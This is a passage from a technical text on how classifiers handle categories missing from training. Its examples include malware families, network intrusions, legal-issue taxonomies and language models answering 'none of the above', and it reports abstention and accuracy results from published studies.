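Developers can easily forget to freeze the labels at the training cutoff. For *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 malicious Android apps from 187 families and took every family name from a published expert report. For 28% of the apps, the report appeared more than a year after someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. A developer who trains on old apps with today's labels therefore gives the classifier names that nobody had published at the time, and the test treats some families as known when they should count as new.

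Marking the changed cases separately matters because they can cause most of the errors. When Bai and colleagues split their apps randomly into training and test sets, two classifiers named the right family for about 97% of the apps. When they instead trained the classifiers on apps from before 2020, 2021 or 2022 and tested them on later apps from families already in the training data, accuracy fell to between 8% and 33%. A developer who looked only at the overall error rate might wrongly attribute these errors to new families.

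Testing with one cut-off date is not enough, because the share of apps from new families can vary widely with the date. Families absent from training accounted for 79% of the later apps with the 2020 split, 29% with the 2021 split and 23% with the 2022 split. A family that first appears between two cut-off dates is new in the earlier split and known in the later one. This can change the share substantially because the ten largest families make up over half of this collection.

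### Withholding categories instead

Withholding some existing categories from training is easier than testing on categories that appeared later, because it doesn't require dated cases. But the test cases from known categories usually come from the same period as the training cases, so the test doesn't capture how those categories change over time. The result also depends heavily on which categories the developer withholds.

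In *Bacterial species identification using MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry and machine learning techniques*, Mortier, Wieme and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to identify more than 1,000 species from mass spectra, which work as fingerprints of a microbe's proteins. The best classifier named the species correctly for 96% of fresh cultures of strains it had trained on, but only 85% of new strains of known species. A neural network's uncertainty distinguished species absent from training from known ones with an AUROC of 0.9997.

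That almost perfect score comes from an easy test. The new species came from a separate study of microbes in food rather than a random selection from the database. The study supplied 271 spectra from six new species. Many belonged to three families with no training examples, and two of those families are yeasts, not bacteria. Mortier and colleagues suggest that this explains the clear separation. They also discarded spectra that matched nothing well in the reference databases, which would have removed any undescribed species.

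Withholding six species at random from the database would probably have made a harder test, because most of them would have had close relatives in the training data. Neither test shows how the classifier would treat the next species discovered. Mortier and colleagues recommend test sets that isolate one kind of difference at a time. Marking later cases as known, changed or new serves the same purpose.

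### Counting categories instead of cases

Cases from one new category tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand of them can provide little more evidence than ten. For example, *FARM* trained its system on eight families of Windows malware and tested it on eight others, with 500 files from each, so the 4,000 test files covered only eight new categories.

| Family absent from training | Files on which FARM abstained |
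|---|---|
| imali | 100% |
| wannacry | 99.8% |
| onlinegames | 96% |
| lydra | 95% |
| hupigon | 93% |
| virut | 86% |
| zlob | 83% |
| vobfus | 20% |

FARM abstained on 84% of the 4,000 files, which came from eight families. If the files were independent, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point. Treating each family as one observation raises the margin to roughly 22 points, and adding another 500 files from each family would barely reduce it.

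Another approach is to count a category as missed if the classifier answers more than half of its cases. By this measure, FARM missed one of eight families, so at 95% confidence its miss rate on such families could be as high as 47%. Showing a miss rate below 10% at the same confidence takes at least 29 independent new categories with no misses, or 46 with one miss.

Malware researchers can collect this many new categories within months. Woolhouse and colleagues counted only slightly more than two new species of human virus a year, and at that rate doctors would need over a decade to collect 29. The categories must also be independent, because thirty malware families that share most of their code are closer to one observation than to thirty.

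The missed family, vobfus, often installs two other programs, fareit and zbot, which were both in the training data. When FARM's developers retrained the network without either program, vobfus formed its own cluster. When they removed only one, vobfus still overlapped with the other. The test also counted families as new if they were withheld from training, even if they were older than families in the training data. WannaCry, which spread in 2017, counted as new, while the training data included GandCrab, which appeared in 2018.

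A low abstention rate can still be enough to reveal a new category if many cases arrive and the classifier's errors on them are independent. If each vobfus file had an independent 20% chance of going to review, the classifier would miss an average of four before abstaining on one. But malware authors often distribute thousands of nearly identical files, and a classifier that misses one copy will probably miss the rest.

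### How Transcend rejects unfamiliar malware

Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds abstention to an existing malware classifier. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, explained why the method works and built a faster successor called Transcendent. Both systems follow the same basic steps:

1. The classifier predicts a category for the new file.
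2. A nonconformity score measures how unlike that category's earlier examples the file is. It could be the distance from the category's centre, or the share of the file's nearest neighbours that belong to other categories.
3. The p-value is the share of the category's earlier examples that score at least as high.
4. The system abstains if the p-value is below that category's threshold.

Developers choose each threshold using predictions on earlier data. Most wrong predictions should have p-values below the threshold, and most correct ones should have p-values above it. If the two sets of p-values overlap heavily, the nonconformity score is a poor choice for that classifier.

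Barbero and colleagues argue that a very low p-value for the predicted category is a sign that either the cases are not exchangeable or the input belongs to no category seen in training, and either would violate one of conformal prediction's two assumptions. Transcend therefore uses conformal statistics to detect when conformal prediction's guarantee may not apply, and it cannot guarantee a limit on how often it misses inputs from new categories.

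The original system scores every training example against all the others, which takes a lot of computing. One of the new versions avoids this by scoring only a separate calibration set. Barbero and colleagues tested their versions on malware data from 2014 to 2019, after removing sources of bias that had affected the original experiments, and report better results than earlier rejection methods. They also note that no such method can detect a new malware family that has the same features as harmless apps, because the classifier will label it harmless and the p-value will look ordinary.

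### Malware families absent from earlier data

The largest test with a time split measures whether a detector can separate malicious files from harmless ones, which is easier than identifying a file's family. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained a detector on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. The test period contained 2,709 files from 75 families with no examples in the training data.

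Joyce and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects what share of flagged files are malicious as the detector catches more of the malicious files. The score was 0.997 on the full test set and 0.899 when the only malicious files were those from the 75 families. This comparison exaggerates the effect of novelty because half of the files in the full test set were malicious, compared with fewer than 1% in the second test. Random guessing would have scored 0.5 on the first and 0.009 on the second.

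A third test, which allows a fairer comparison, combined the same harmless files with 6,315 malicious ones that every antivirus product had missed at first. The score was only 0.572, even though malicious files were more than twice as common as in the test of new families. Files from new families were therefore much easier to detect than files that had evaded antivirus products.

Like the chest X-ray system that only separated normal from abnormal images, this detector benefits from a broad category. A file from a new malware family is still malicious, so the detector can still label it correctly. The result supports falling back on a broad category when a specific one is missing, but it doesn't show whether a classifier that sorts malware into families would abstain.

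The 75 families could provide strong evidence, since no misses among them would support a miss rate below 4%. But a single score for all their files cannot show whether the detector missed some families entirely. Joyce and colleagues also included only families with at least ten files in the test period. A family absent from a year's sample might also be old and rare rather than new.

Bai and colleagues tested their two classifiers, AndMFC and Meta-MAMC, on apps from new families. Neither classifier could abstain, so every answer for these apps was wrong. The last two columns give the largest share of the new families' apps that each classifier assigned to a single old family.

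| Training apps from before | New families | Apps from new families | AndMFC | Meta-MAMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 87 | 2,896 | 41% | 24% |
| 2021 | 58 | 885 | 13% | 33% |
| 2022 | 38 | 546 | 17% | 29% |

With the 2020 split, AndMFC assigned almost 1,200 apps from new families to one old family. An analyst who saw those results would conclude that a familiar threat had suddenly become more common. An unexplained surge in one category is therefore a reason to examine some of its cases, even if the classifier is confident about them.

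The same confusion can affect the labels used to judge the test. ClarAVy, a program that derives family names from antivirus results, contradicted the expert reports on 37% of the apps it named. ClarAVy and a similar program agreed with each other but not with the experts on a quarter of the apps they both named. ClarAVy assigned 145 apps from Godfather, a family that steals banking details, to Cerberus, the older family Godfather descends from. A test based on those labels would mark the apps as known and count a classifier's identical mistake as correct.

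*EMBER2024* also takes its family names from ClarAVy, so its 75 families may include old ones under new names and omit some that are new. The error rate could differ for this dataset because most of its files are Windows programs. Expert reports can also be wrong, and some of the disagreements are about names or the boundary between related families.

### Known families that change

A system that detects new families by their distance from old ones will also abstain on old families that have changed. *FARM* tested this with newer versions of its eight training families. Its network turns each file into 32 features and learns to place files from the same family close together. FARM then finds dense clusters within each family and abstains on files too far from the nearest cluster's centre.

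FARM's developers also recorded which family it would have chosen for each file it abstained on, so readers can count false abstentions directly. The table gives results for five of the eight families and the total for all eight.

| Family | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Abstained, would have been right | Abstained, would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yuner | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fareit | 333 | 0 | 37 | 130 |
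| zbot | 200 | 25 | 231 | 44 |
| simda | 141 | 104 | 134 | 121 |
| upatre | 126 | 16 | 120 | 238 |
| All eight | 2,566 | 157 | 690 | 587 |

Abstaining reduced the error rate from 19% across all files to 6% among those FARM classified. Analysts would have to review the other 32% of files, over half of which FARM would have classified correctly.

The totals combine families with very different results. Abstention worked well for fareit, removing every error along with 37 correct answers. For zbot, more than four in five abstentions were false. For simda, FARM sent half the files to review and still got 42% of its remaining answers wrong, so the changes had moved many files close to the wrong family rather than away from every family.

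Known families that have changed can overload the review queue, as a new scanner can. If 100 of 10,000 files came from new families and the rest came from known families that had changed as much as these, FARM would send 84 of the new files and about 3,160 of the known ones to review. But real traffic would include many unchanged files.

### Intrusion detectors moved to another year

Network attacks are an even harsher test of changed categories. Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, used two public collections of network traffic recorded in university-scale test networks, one from 2017 and one from 2018. They trained detectors on each collection and tested them on the other.

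Both years had the same seven categories, one for harmless traffic and six for types of attack, because Ahmed and colleagues dropped attack types that were missing or too rare in either year. The study therefore measures changes within known categories and provides no direct evidence about new ones. The changes were large, partly because the attackers used different tools. For example, the 2017 attacks that flooded a server from many computers used a program called LOIC, while the 2018 data included attacks that used another program, HOIC.

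The main baseline was a model built from many decision trees. The table shows how much of the traffic in each of five categories this model labelled correctly.

| Category | Trained on 2017, tested on 2018 | Trained on 2018, tested on 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98% | 93% |
| Botnet | 0% | 19% |
| Password guessing (SSH) | 33% | 78% |
| Flooding from many computers | 60% | 0% |
| Web attacks | 2% | 6% |

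When the detectors trained on 2017 traffic misclassified an attack, they usually labelled it as harmless rather than as another type of attack. Some of the 2018 attacks had moved into the region of the detectors' feature space that harmless traffic occupied in 2017.

Ahmed and colleagues then added conformal prediction sets, designed to contain the right category 90% of the time, and abstained whenever a set did not contain exactly one category. The baseline gave these results:

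| | Trained on 2017, tested on 2018 | Trained on 2018, tested on 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets containing the right category | 15% | 26% |
| Traffic on which it abstained | 84% | 54% |
| Accuracy on the traffic it answered | 97.9% | 42.3% |

One version of the model used ranks and ratios instead of the original measurements. When it moved from 2017 data to 2018 data, only 1.6% of its prediction sets contained the right category. The data had changed too much over the year to meet the exchangeability assumption that the coverage guarantee needs.

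The accuracy figures are the strongest evidence against relying on abstention alone. The same method on the same pair of datasets had a selective risk of 2% in one direction and 58% in the other, and an operator without labels from the new year could not have known which risk applied. Even the 97.9% accuracy is hard to interpret, because the baseline answered only 16% of the 2018 traffic. Harmless traffic made up 28% of the 2018 data, so it could account for all of those answers.

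### Monitoring without labels

Operators often want to know whether a detector still works before experts have labelled any recent traffic. One common method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. The operator sets a confidence threshold so that the share of calibration cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model was 98% accurate, for example, 98% of the cases should be above the threshold. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of current accuracy.

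Ahmed and colleagues found that this method can make a useless model look accurate. One of their neural networks labelled all the traffic harmless with more than 99% confidence. Its estimated accuracy was 100% in all six trials that included it, but its true accuracy was 28.5% on 2018 traffic and 44.9% on 2017 traffic, matching the share of harmless traffic in each year.

In twelve trials, the researchers used the estimate to choose among models. They never chose the best one, and in six trials they chose a model that detected no attacks. Choosing the model that agreed most often with a second one worked little better, yielding the best model twice and a useless one three times. Two models can agree because both label everything harmless.

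The abstention rate gave the right warning in all twelve trials. It should be about 10% on traffic like the calibration data, but it rose to between 42% and 85% for the baseline and to between 59% and 97% for the versions with altered features. Ahmed and colleagues recommend it as the main alarm for a detector whose recent cases have no labels. It requires no extra computation and no second model.

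The paper's claim that high confidence cannot stop this alarm from working is too strong. A model would never abstain if, for every input, it gave "harmless" a probability above the conformal cut-off and gave no other category enough to qualify. The paper's conformal results come from models built from decision trees, but the network that labelled everything harmless was a different type of model.

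The twelve trials also involved only one pair of datasets, and the changes affected most of the traffic. A single new category would be much harder to notice. If the normal abstention rate is 10% and the classifier abstains on every case from a new category that makes up 1% of traffic, the rate rises only to 10.9%. An operator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 7,000 cases, including 70 from the new category, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

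Nor is a clear alarm evidence of new categories, since this study contained none.

### Attack families left out of training

In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) shows that a classifier can also fail to flag an attack from an unfamiliar family. He trained a small neural network on two collections of network traffic, the 2017 traffic from the previous study and an older public benchmark called UNSW-NB15, leaving out one attack family at a time. The network first estimates whether a connection is an attack, then divides its confidence among the known categories. If the largest share is below a threshold, it abstains from naming a category.

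| Average result for the left-out family | UNSW-NB15 (nine families) | 2017 traffic (seven families) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained, threshold of 50% | 37.5% | about 0% |
| Abstained, threshold of 99% | 97% | 18% |

On UNSW-NB15, an operator could choose a threshold that suits the number of reviewers available, although a 50% threshold worked very unevenly, with the network abstaining on 92% of one left-out attack family and 3% of another. On the 2017 traffic, no threshold in the test worked well. The network labelled about 94% of the left-out attacks as normal traffic, and its median confidence was at least 99.9% for five of the seven families. An operator monitoring the abstention rate at the 50% threshold would have seen no change.

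Under Chow's rule, 50% is the right threshold when a review costs half as much as an error, if the probabilities are accurate. They were accurate for the known families in the 2017 traffic, but not for the family left out. Checking calibration on known categories therefore cannot show that a threshold will work on new ones.

Here too, the network identified the broad category (attack or harmless) more reliably than the specific one (the attack family). Santillana reports that the network's AUROC for separating left-out attacks from harmless traffic was at least 0.85 for all nine UNSW-NB15 families, and 0.99 for the family on which it abstained only 3% of the time.

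The exception was port scanning in the 2017 traffic, which had an AUROC of 0.43, worse than chance. In a port scan, an attacker tries many entry points to find an open one. Santillana attributes the low score to the input, because each connection in a scan can look ordinary and the pattern appears only across many connections. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a model built from decision trees reached 0.83 on the same connections.

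A test in date order gave a similar result. The network trained on attacks from the first days of the 2017 recording and detected port scans, which appeared only on the last day, with an AUROC of 0.56. This test separates training and test data by date, but it includes only one new category, and the organisers of the recording had scheduled the attacks themselves. Santillana cautions that results on left-out benchmark families do not measure real-world performance against new attacks.

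He also trained a version with an "unknown" category on the malware in *EMBER2024*, using 2.19 million files without a known family as examples of that category, and tested it on files from later weeks. Wacatac, a known family, had changed by then. The network recognised only 13% of Wacatac files and labelled 85% "unknown", which would send them to an analyst instead of giving them a wrong name. Removing the "unknown" category raised the average F1 on files from known families by 11 percentage points. A developer who compared the two versions on that score alone would deploy the one without the category, which has to assign every file from a new family to an existing one.

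## New legal issues that overlap old categories

Suppose a tenant writes to a legal help service because a letting agent refused her a flat. A screening company's program had given her a low score, and nobody will explain how. The letter concerns housing and consumer credit, and a classifier with those categories can correctly assign both. Neither covers her main question of whether she can challenge a decision made by a program. A credit adviser might look for mistakes in her file, but the file could be accurate and the score still unfair.

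The skin photographs and malware files in earlier sections each had one correct category. A legal document often has several, called labels, and a new issue usually appears alongside old ones. The tenant's letter fits at least one existing category, so a test that flags only documents that fit none would miss the new issue in it.

### Why the highest score stays high

A classifier that assigns several labels usually replaces softmax with a separate calculation for each one:

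score of label i = 1 / [1 + exp(−zᵢ)]

Logits of 3 for housing, 1.5 for consumer credit and −3 for employment give scores of 0.95, 0.82 and 0.05. The scores need not add up to 1, so the classifier can give every label a low score and assign none. That makes it easier to abstain on a completely unfamiliar document, but it doesn't help with the tenant's letter. Her letter is about housing, and the new issue it raises doesn't make it any less so, so the housing score stays high.

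A classifier can also give high scores to labels that the text barely supports. Spot, a classifier from Suffolk LIT Lab, a legal technology group at Suffolk Law School, takes a layperson's description of a problem and lists the likely legal issues. Illinois Legal Aid Online's *Spot Classsifer API Docs* shows its output for the sentence "My landlord is trying to evict me". Each score has a lower and an upper bound. The table gives five of the ten labels.

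| Label | Lower bound | Score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Eviction from a home | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Eviction from a shelter or group home | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Eviction from private rental housing | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Title and ownership defenses | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The sentence mentions neither a shelter nor a dispute over ownership. Housing gets the lowest score, although every eviction from a home is a housing matter. An operator could require a lower bound of at least 0.6, which would remove the shelter and ownership labels but also the correct label "Eviction from a home".

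### Checking each label and what is left over

A system can test each assigned label separately instead of relying on the highest score. For each label, it compares the document with earlier documents that had that label and computes a conformal p-value. A tenant's letter, for example, might look unusual among housing letters even though the housing label is right.

These tests produce more false alarms as the number of labels grows. If ordinary documents have five labels each and every test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 23% of ordinary documents will trigger at least one. Testing each label at the 1% level keeps that share below 5%, but a p-value that low requires at least 99 calibration documents for each label.

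The other check measures how much of the content the assigned labels leave unexplained. Suppose a network has three features, for housing, credit and automated decisions, and their values for the tenant's letter are (0.9, 0.7, 0.6). The housing and credit labels together can account for (0.9, 0.7, 0), which leaves 0.6 on the third feature. Squared, this is 0.36 of a total squared length of 1.66, or 22%. For an ordinary letter about a refusal over unpaid debts, with values (0.9, 0.7, 0.1), the unexplained share is under 1%.

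People also describe things with no legal importance, so a letter about an eviction and a sick dog would have a large leftover part too. The check fails if the network never learned a feature for automated decisions, and it misses issues that are entirely new combinations of familiar elements. Counting how often two labels have appeared together might catch some of those.

If either check flags a problem, the system can abstain on part of the letter, sending the tenant to a housing lawyer at once and asking a reviewer to look at the rest. Ordinary accuracy figures don't measure this benefit. If the test labels come from the old taxonomy, a classifier that returns "housing" and "consumer credit" gets a perfect score. Only relabelling the letter with a later taxonomy would reveal the missing third label.

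### EuroVoc and collections of EU law

Most research on classifying legal documents over time uses EuroVoc, the European Union's subject thesaurus. The EU first published EuroVoc in 1984, and the EU Publications Office uses it to index laws and other documents. It has more than 7,000 concepts, arranged in 21 domains and 127 narrower groups (Walhain, Albouze and colleagues, 2025, *The EuroVoc Thesaurus*).

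*Extreme Multi-Label Legal Text Classification* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset of 57,000 EU laws with about five EuroVoc labels each. The laws used only 4,271 of the EuroVoc labels. Of these, 163 were absent from the 45,000 training laws, and another 3,362 appeared in 50 or fewer. At least 3,525 of the 4,271 labels (about 83%) therefore had too few examples for the 1% test above.

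The researchers ranked the labels for each law and measured how many of the top five were correct, adjusting for laws with fewer than five labels. The best ordinary network scored 0.766 overall but only 0.029 on the 163 unseen labels. Even a program that assigned a label whenever its name appeared in the text scored higher on the unseen labels, at 0.194. A network that compared the law with the words in each label's name scored 0.438 on them.

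Using that second network for the unseen labels left the combined score at 0.766, because those labels were rare in the test laws. A developer who looked only at the overall score would see no difference between a system that almost always missed new labels and one that often found them. The improvement also depended on EuroVoc already having a name for each concept, so it would not help the tenant until someone added her issue to the taxonomy.

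### How broad categories hide new issues

*MultiEURLEX* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2021) uses a larger collection of 65,000 laws, with those from 1958 to 2010 for training and those from 2010 to 2016 for development and testing. It also replaces each specific label with a broader category from one of three levels of the thesaurus. The number of labels that first appear in the later laws depends on the level.

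| EuroVoc level | Categories | Used in training laws | First used in later laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (broadest) | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 2 | 127 | 127 | 0 |
| 3 | 567 | 500 | 11 |
| All concepts | 7,390 | 4,220 | 371 |

A developer looking only at the two broadest levels would conclude that nothing new had happened. Some of the 371 concepts may have been in the thesaurus for years without appearing in a training law, so the figure is not a direct count of new legal issues. It still shows that broad categories can hide many concepts that are absent from the training laws.

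Broad categories worked well as a fallback for X-rays and malware, where "abnormal" or "malicious" was often enough to act on. Likewise, "housing" may be enough to choose a lawyer for the tenant. But a service that records only "housing" cannot tell that complaints about screening scores have tripled, so it would not know to train its lawyers on them.

### Accuracy on later laws

Several studies have compared random splits with time splits. *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2022) used the same EU laws and 36,500 UK laws. For a law with k correct labels, the score in the table is the percentage of the classifier's top k labels that are correct. The last row comes from *MultiEURLEX*, which used a different network.

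| Laws and size of taxonomy | Random split | Time split |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 18 topics | 92.9 | 83.6 |
| UK, 69 topics | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| EU, 21 categories | 89.5 | 84.2 |
| EU, 127 categories | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| EU, 7,390 concepts | 74.0 | 48.4 |

Every category in the two smaller EU taxonomies appeared in the training laws, so new categories cannot explain the falls there. The wording and the mix of topics had changed. On biomedical articles with 116 categories, accuracy fell only from 72.3 to 70.4.

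Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, found that classifiers trained on the newer half of a collection did better than those trained on the older half, with equal numbers of documents in each. This held in all six of their tasks, which included cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Training on both halves gave even better results.

Training in date order, one period after another, beat ordinary training in three of the six tasks. In the other three, the classifier adapted too closely to recent documents, though methods that preserved or replayed older knowledge usually reduced this problem. The results also depended on the choice of test date. With the 127 EU categories, training in date order did better than ordinary training on a single time split but slightly worse when averaged over many splits.

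In *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, Liu, Han and Huang (2026) tried to adapt a classifier of EU laws to later laws without using labels for them. They trained it on laws from 1958 to 1985, using the 21 broadest categories. Before adaptation, its F1, pooled over all labels, was 81.1% on laws from the same period and 64.5% on laws from 2011 to 2016. Their method, KARITA, picks out unfamiliar later laws, finds three similar older laws for each, replaces some terms in the older laws with synonyms and retrains the classifier on the result. This raised F1 on the later laws to 73.7%, compared with 86.1% for a classifier trained on labelled laws from the later period.

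All of these studies measure accuracy as the law changes, but none lets the classifier abstain, so none shows how often it would detect a new issue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that KARITA does not explicitly model entirely new concepts.

KARITA's method for identifying unfamiliar laws still provides useful evidence about the highest label score. One of its signals requires that score to be below 0.5, so a single confident label prevents it from triggering. Another signal measures how rare a law's EuroVoc terms were in the older laws. Of the 10% of later laws with the rarest terms, only 45% also triggered the first signal. Unusual terms do not always mean a new issue, but a system that relied on low confidence would have failed to flag most of these laws.

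The terminology signal averages over all the terms it finds, so it can obscure a new issue that appears among old ones. Suppose a law has nine terms that each appeared in a fifth of older laws, and one that appeared in only one in 10,000. The rare term alone would score 9.2, but the average is 2.4, not far above the 1.6 of a law with only common terms. Taking the maximum would make the new issue easier to detect but would cause more false alarms. The signal also ignores any term that EuroVoc lacks. Liu and colleagues used the 2025 edition, which may contain terms added after the laws appeared.

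### How legal taxonomies change

Anyone can propose a EuroVoc concept. A central team drafts a definition and finds a place for it, a working group of librarians and terminologists discusses it, and a committee of EU institutions decides whether to accept it. Translators then put accepted concepts into 23 more languages before one of the twice-yearly releases. The December 2012 edition added 85 concepts, bringing the total to 6,883, according to *Upcoming release of EuroVoc 4.4, EU's multilingual thesaurus* (Durusau, 2012). It included a revision for the Lisbon Treaty, which had taken effect three years earlier.

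Legal aid services in the United States have a less formal process. They built their older taxonomy, the National Subject Matter Index, in the 2000s, mainly to track their own work, billing and grants. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *A Human Centered Taxonomy of Legal Problems* (2018) reports that the researcher revising the index noticed that people on Reddit often asked about online privacy and the use of other people's creative work. Legal aid taxonomies had no category for these questions, probably because funders did not support such cases. An estimate of new issues based only on cases that legal aid accepts would also miss these questions.

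The revision became the Legal Issues Taxonomy, or LIST, which supplies Spot's labels. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Issues Taxonomy (LIST)* describes how the lab checked drafts with legal experts, compared them with other services' lists and invited public comments. The lab also planned to group Reddit posts by topic automatically and check whether the taxonomy covered every group. This can reveal an unlisted issue, but only after enough people have written about it. LIST lets one issue belong to several broader categories, so "eviction" can fall under both "housing" and "renting".

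A taxonomy's rules can prevent people from recording that an issue is partly new. Illinois Legal Aid Online's *Tagging content* tells staff that a page with an "other" tag should have no further topic tags. Under that rule, staff could tag an article about screening scores as housing or "other", but not both.

### What intake systems do with unmatched requests

Illinois Legal Aid Online's website asks visitors to choose a legal problem from a list or describe it in their own words. The organisation's *Natural language processing of legal problem* sets out a plan for descriptions that match no term exactly. Under this plan, two classifiers, Spot and Houston AI, each suggest labels, and the visitor picks from a short menu. For "I can't afford my groceries", one suggests bankruptcy and the other suggests food benefits, so the visitor sees both.

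Neither classifier returned anything useful for "my spouse beat me up", and under the plan that visitor goes to the top of the full list. Domestic violence is a familiar legal issue, so an empty result is weak evidence that an issue is new. The list also contains only existing categories, so a visitor with a new problem would have to pick the nearest one, and the service would have no record that the problem did not fit.

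Language models have made intake much more accurate. In *That's So FETCH*, Steenhuis (2025) tested a system called FETCH on 419 real requests to the Oregon State Bar's lawyer referral service. The system combines three inexpensive language models with Spot and a keyword search, and shows the two most likely of 244 categories. FETCH scored 97.4%, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5 alone and 59.4% for Spot alone.

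Staff had labelled about 300 of the requests with only one of 15 broad categories, so the score mostly measures sorting into those categories. The system also got half credit when it chose the right broad category but the wrong specific one. One request concerned a wedding planner who used a couple's photographs in advertising. Staff had filed it under consumer law, while FETCH suggested privacy and trademarks. Steenhuis called the case ambiguous, and it could reasonably have had all three labels.

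FETCH can assign categories, ask for more information or classify a request as "no legal problem", an option that only 19 requests tested. It has no separate option for legal problems missing from its taxonomy. When its confidence is low, it asks up to three questions, such as whether "I am getting kicked out" refers to an eviction. This settles many ambiguous requests without human help. But a request that combines a clear housing problem with a new legal issue might never trigger the questions.

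The follow-up, *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (2026), reports that asking questions made classification more accurate, but inexpensive models wrote poor questions, so the system needed GPT-5 to write them. The system also gathered facts unevenly across areas of law, including domestic violence, where family lawyers have standard screening questions.

### When a filing deadline is running

A wrong referral or a slow review can make an applicant miss a deadline. Steenhuis warns that misdirected applicants may lose their housing or custody of their children while they wait for the right help. Legal aid organisations also have limited capacity for review. They received nearly 2 million requests in 2022 and turned away about half for lack of resources, according to the Stanford Legal Design Lab.

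The best threshold can rise and then fall as a deadline approaches. In the invented example below, a review counts as a loss of 5, a missed deadline counts as a loss of 100, and a wrong referral does no harm if someone corrects it in time.

| Time left | Chance of missing the deadline after a wrong referral | Chance after a review | Abstain below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 20% | 0% | 75% |
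| One week | 80% | 5% | 87.5% |
| Two days | 100% | 50% | 45% |

With three weeks left, a lawyer who gets the case by mistake usually has time to pass it on. With one week left, a mistake is much harder to correct, but a reviewer can still help. With two days left, a review is so likely to come too late that the system should answer unless its answer is probably wrong.

These thresholds assume that the applicant must wait for the review. Partial abstention avoids much of that delay, since a housing lawyer can answer an eviction claim while someone else works out whether the tenant can challenge her score. This works only if the new issue has no earlier deadline of its own. An intake system can collect any court date before classifying the problem and put urgent cases first, whatever their category. Some applicants already volunteer the date, as in one of the Oregon requests, which gave the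 date of a contested hearing over a stalking order.

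## Language models given a list of categories

A language model can classify cases without training on the taxonomy. The developer lists the categories in the prompt, adds the case and asks which category fits. The developer can add a category by typing its name and definition. The model also has knowledge from outside the list. A network trained on eight skin diagnoses has no output for a scar, but a language model that reads images was probably trained on many images of scars and could reply that none of the eight fits. In experiments, such models often choose a listed category anyway.

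### New to the list and new to the model

For most of the classifiers in earlier sections, a category missing from the taxonomy was missing from the training data too. With a language model, a category can be missing from the list but present in the training data, or the other way around. For example, a model whose training data end in mid-2019 might be given a list that includes a category introduced in 2020.

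| | Familiar to the model | New to the model |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | A mole, on a list of skin diagnoses | COVID-19, after a hospital adds it to the list in 2020 |
| Missing from the list | A scar, on the same list of skin diagnoses | COVID-19 in December 2019 |

Cases like the scar are common in customer service. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) describes CLINC150, a benchmark with 150 types of request and some requests that match none of them. If someone asks a banking assistant about the weather, the request fits no category on the list, but any language model can recognize it.

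When a category is on the list but new to the model, the model depends on the definition in the prompt. A definition of COVID-19 as "fever, cough and shadows on both lungs" would also fit many other infections. If the category is also missing from the list, the model has neither a definition nor training data on the disease, and can only detect that no familiar category fits well.

### Two tests that belong together

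Researchers usually remove the right option from a multiple-choice question and count how often the model replies that none applies. A model that always gave this reply would score 100%, so researchers also need a second test, where they keep the right option and count needless abstentions. If a model abstains on 60% of questions in both tests, its abstentions can't be used to tell whether the list is complete.

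*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) reports both tests on models that read images and text. Each question showed a photograph of, for example, a bird or a dog, with four descriptions. In the first test, "none of the above" replaced the correct description. The table shows how often two models chose that option.

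| Model | Class names in the options | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 3.2% | 3.83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 20.0% | 11.33% |
| InternVL 2.5-8B | No | 17.7% | 33.5% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Both models scored close to 100% on an easier set of dog questions, with wrong options from unrelated subjects. A developer who tests a medical prompt with only absurd alternatives would therefore learn very little.

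In the second test, adding "none of the above" to the four original options lowered InternVL's accuracy on birds from 61.4% to 55.7%.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues mainly studied a preference for long options, which may explain part of the failure. Qwen's accuracy on birds fell from 65% to 27% when the right description was shorter than the wrong ones, and "none of the above" is even shorter. Writing that option as a full sentence might help, but they did not test this.

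A model can also choose "none of the above" because the image is unclear. When the researchers blurred the photographs but kept the right option, InternVL chose "none of the above" for 85–97% of them. Offering "none of these categories" and "cannot tell from this image" as separate replies would help reviewers tell whether the problem was the list of categories or the image.

### How people and models handle "none of the above"

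In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on exam questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy fell by 30–50% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer, but hardly changed when it replaced a wrong one. With the right answer replaced, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. In a classroom study the paper cites, students' average scores also fell, from 61% to 42%, when "none of the above" was the right answer. The students and models answered different questions, so these figures cannot be used to judge whether people or models handle such questions better.

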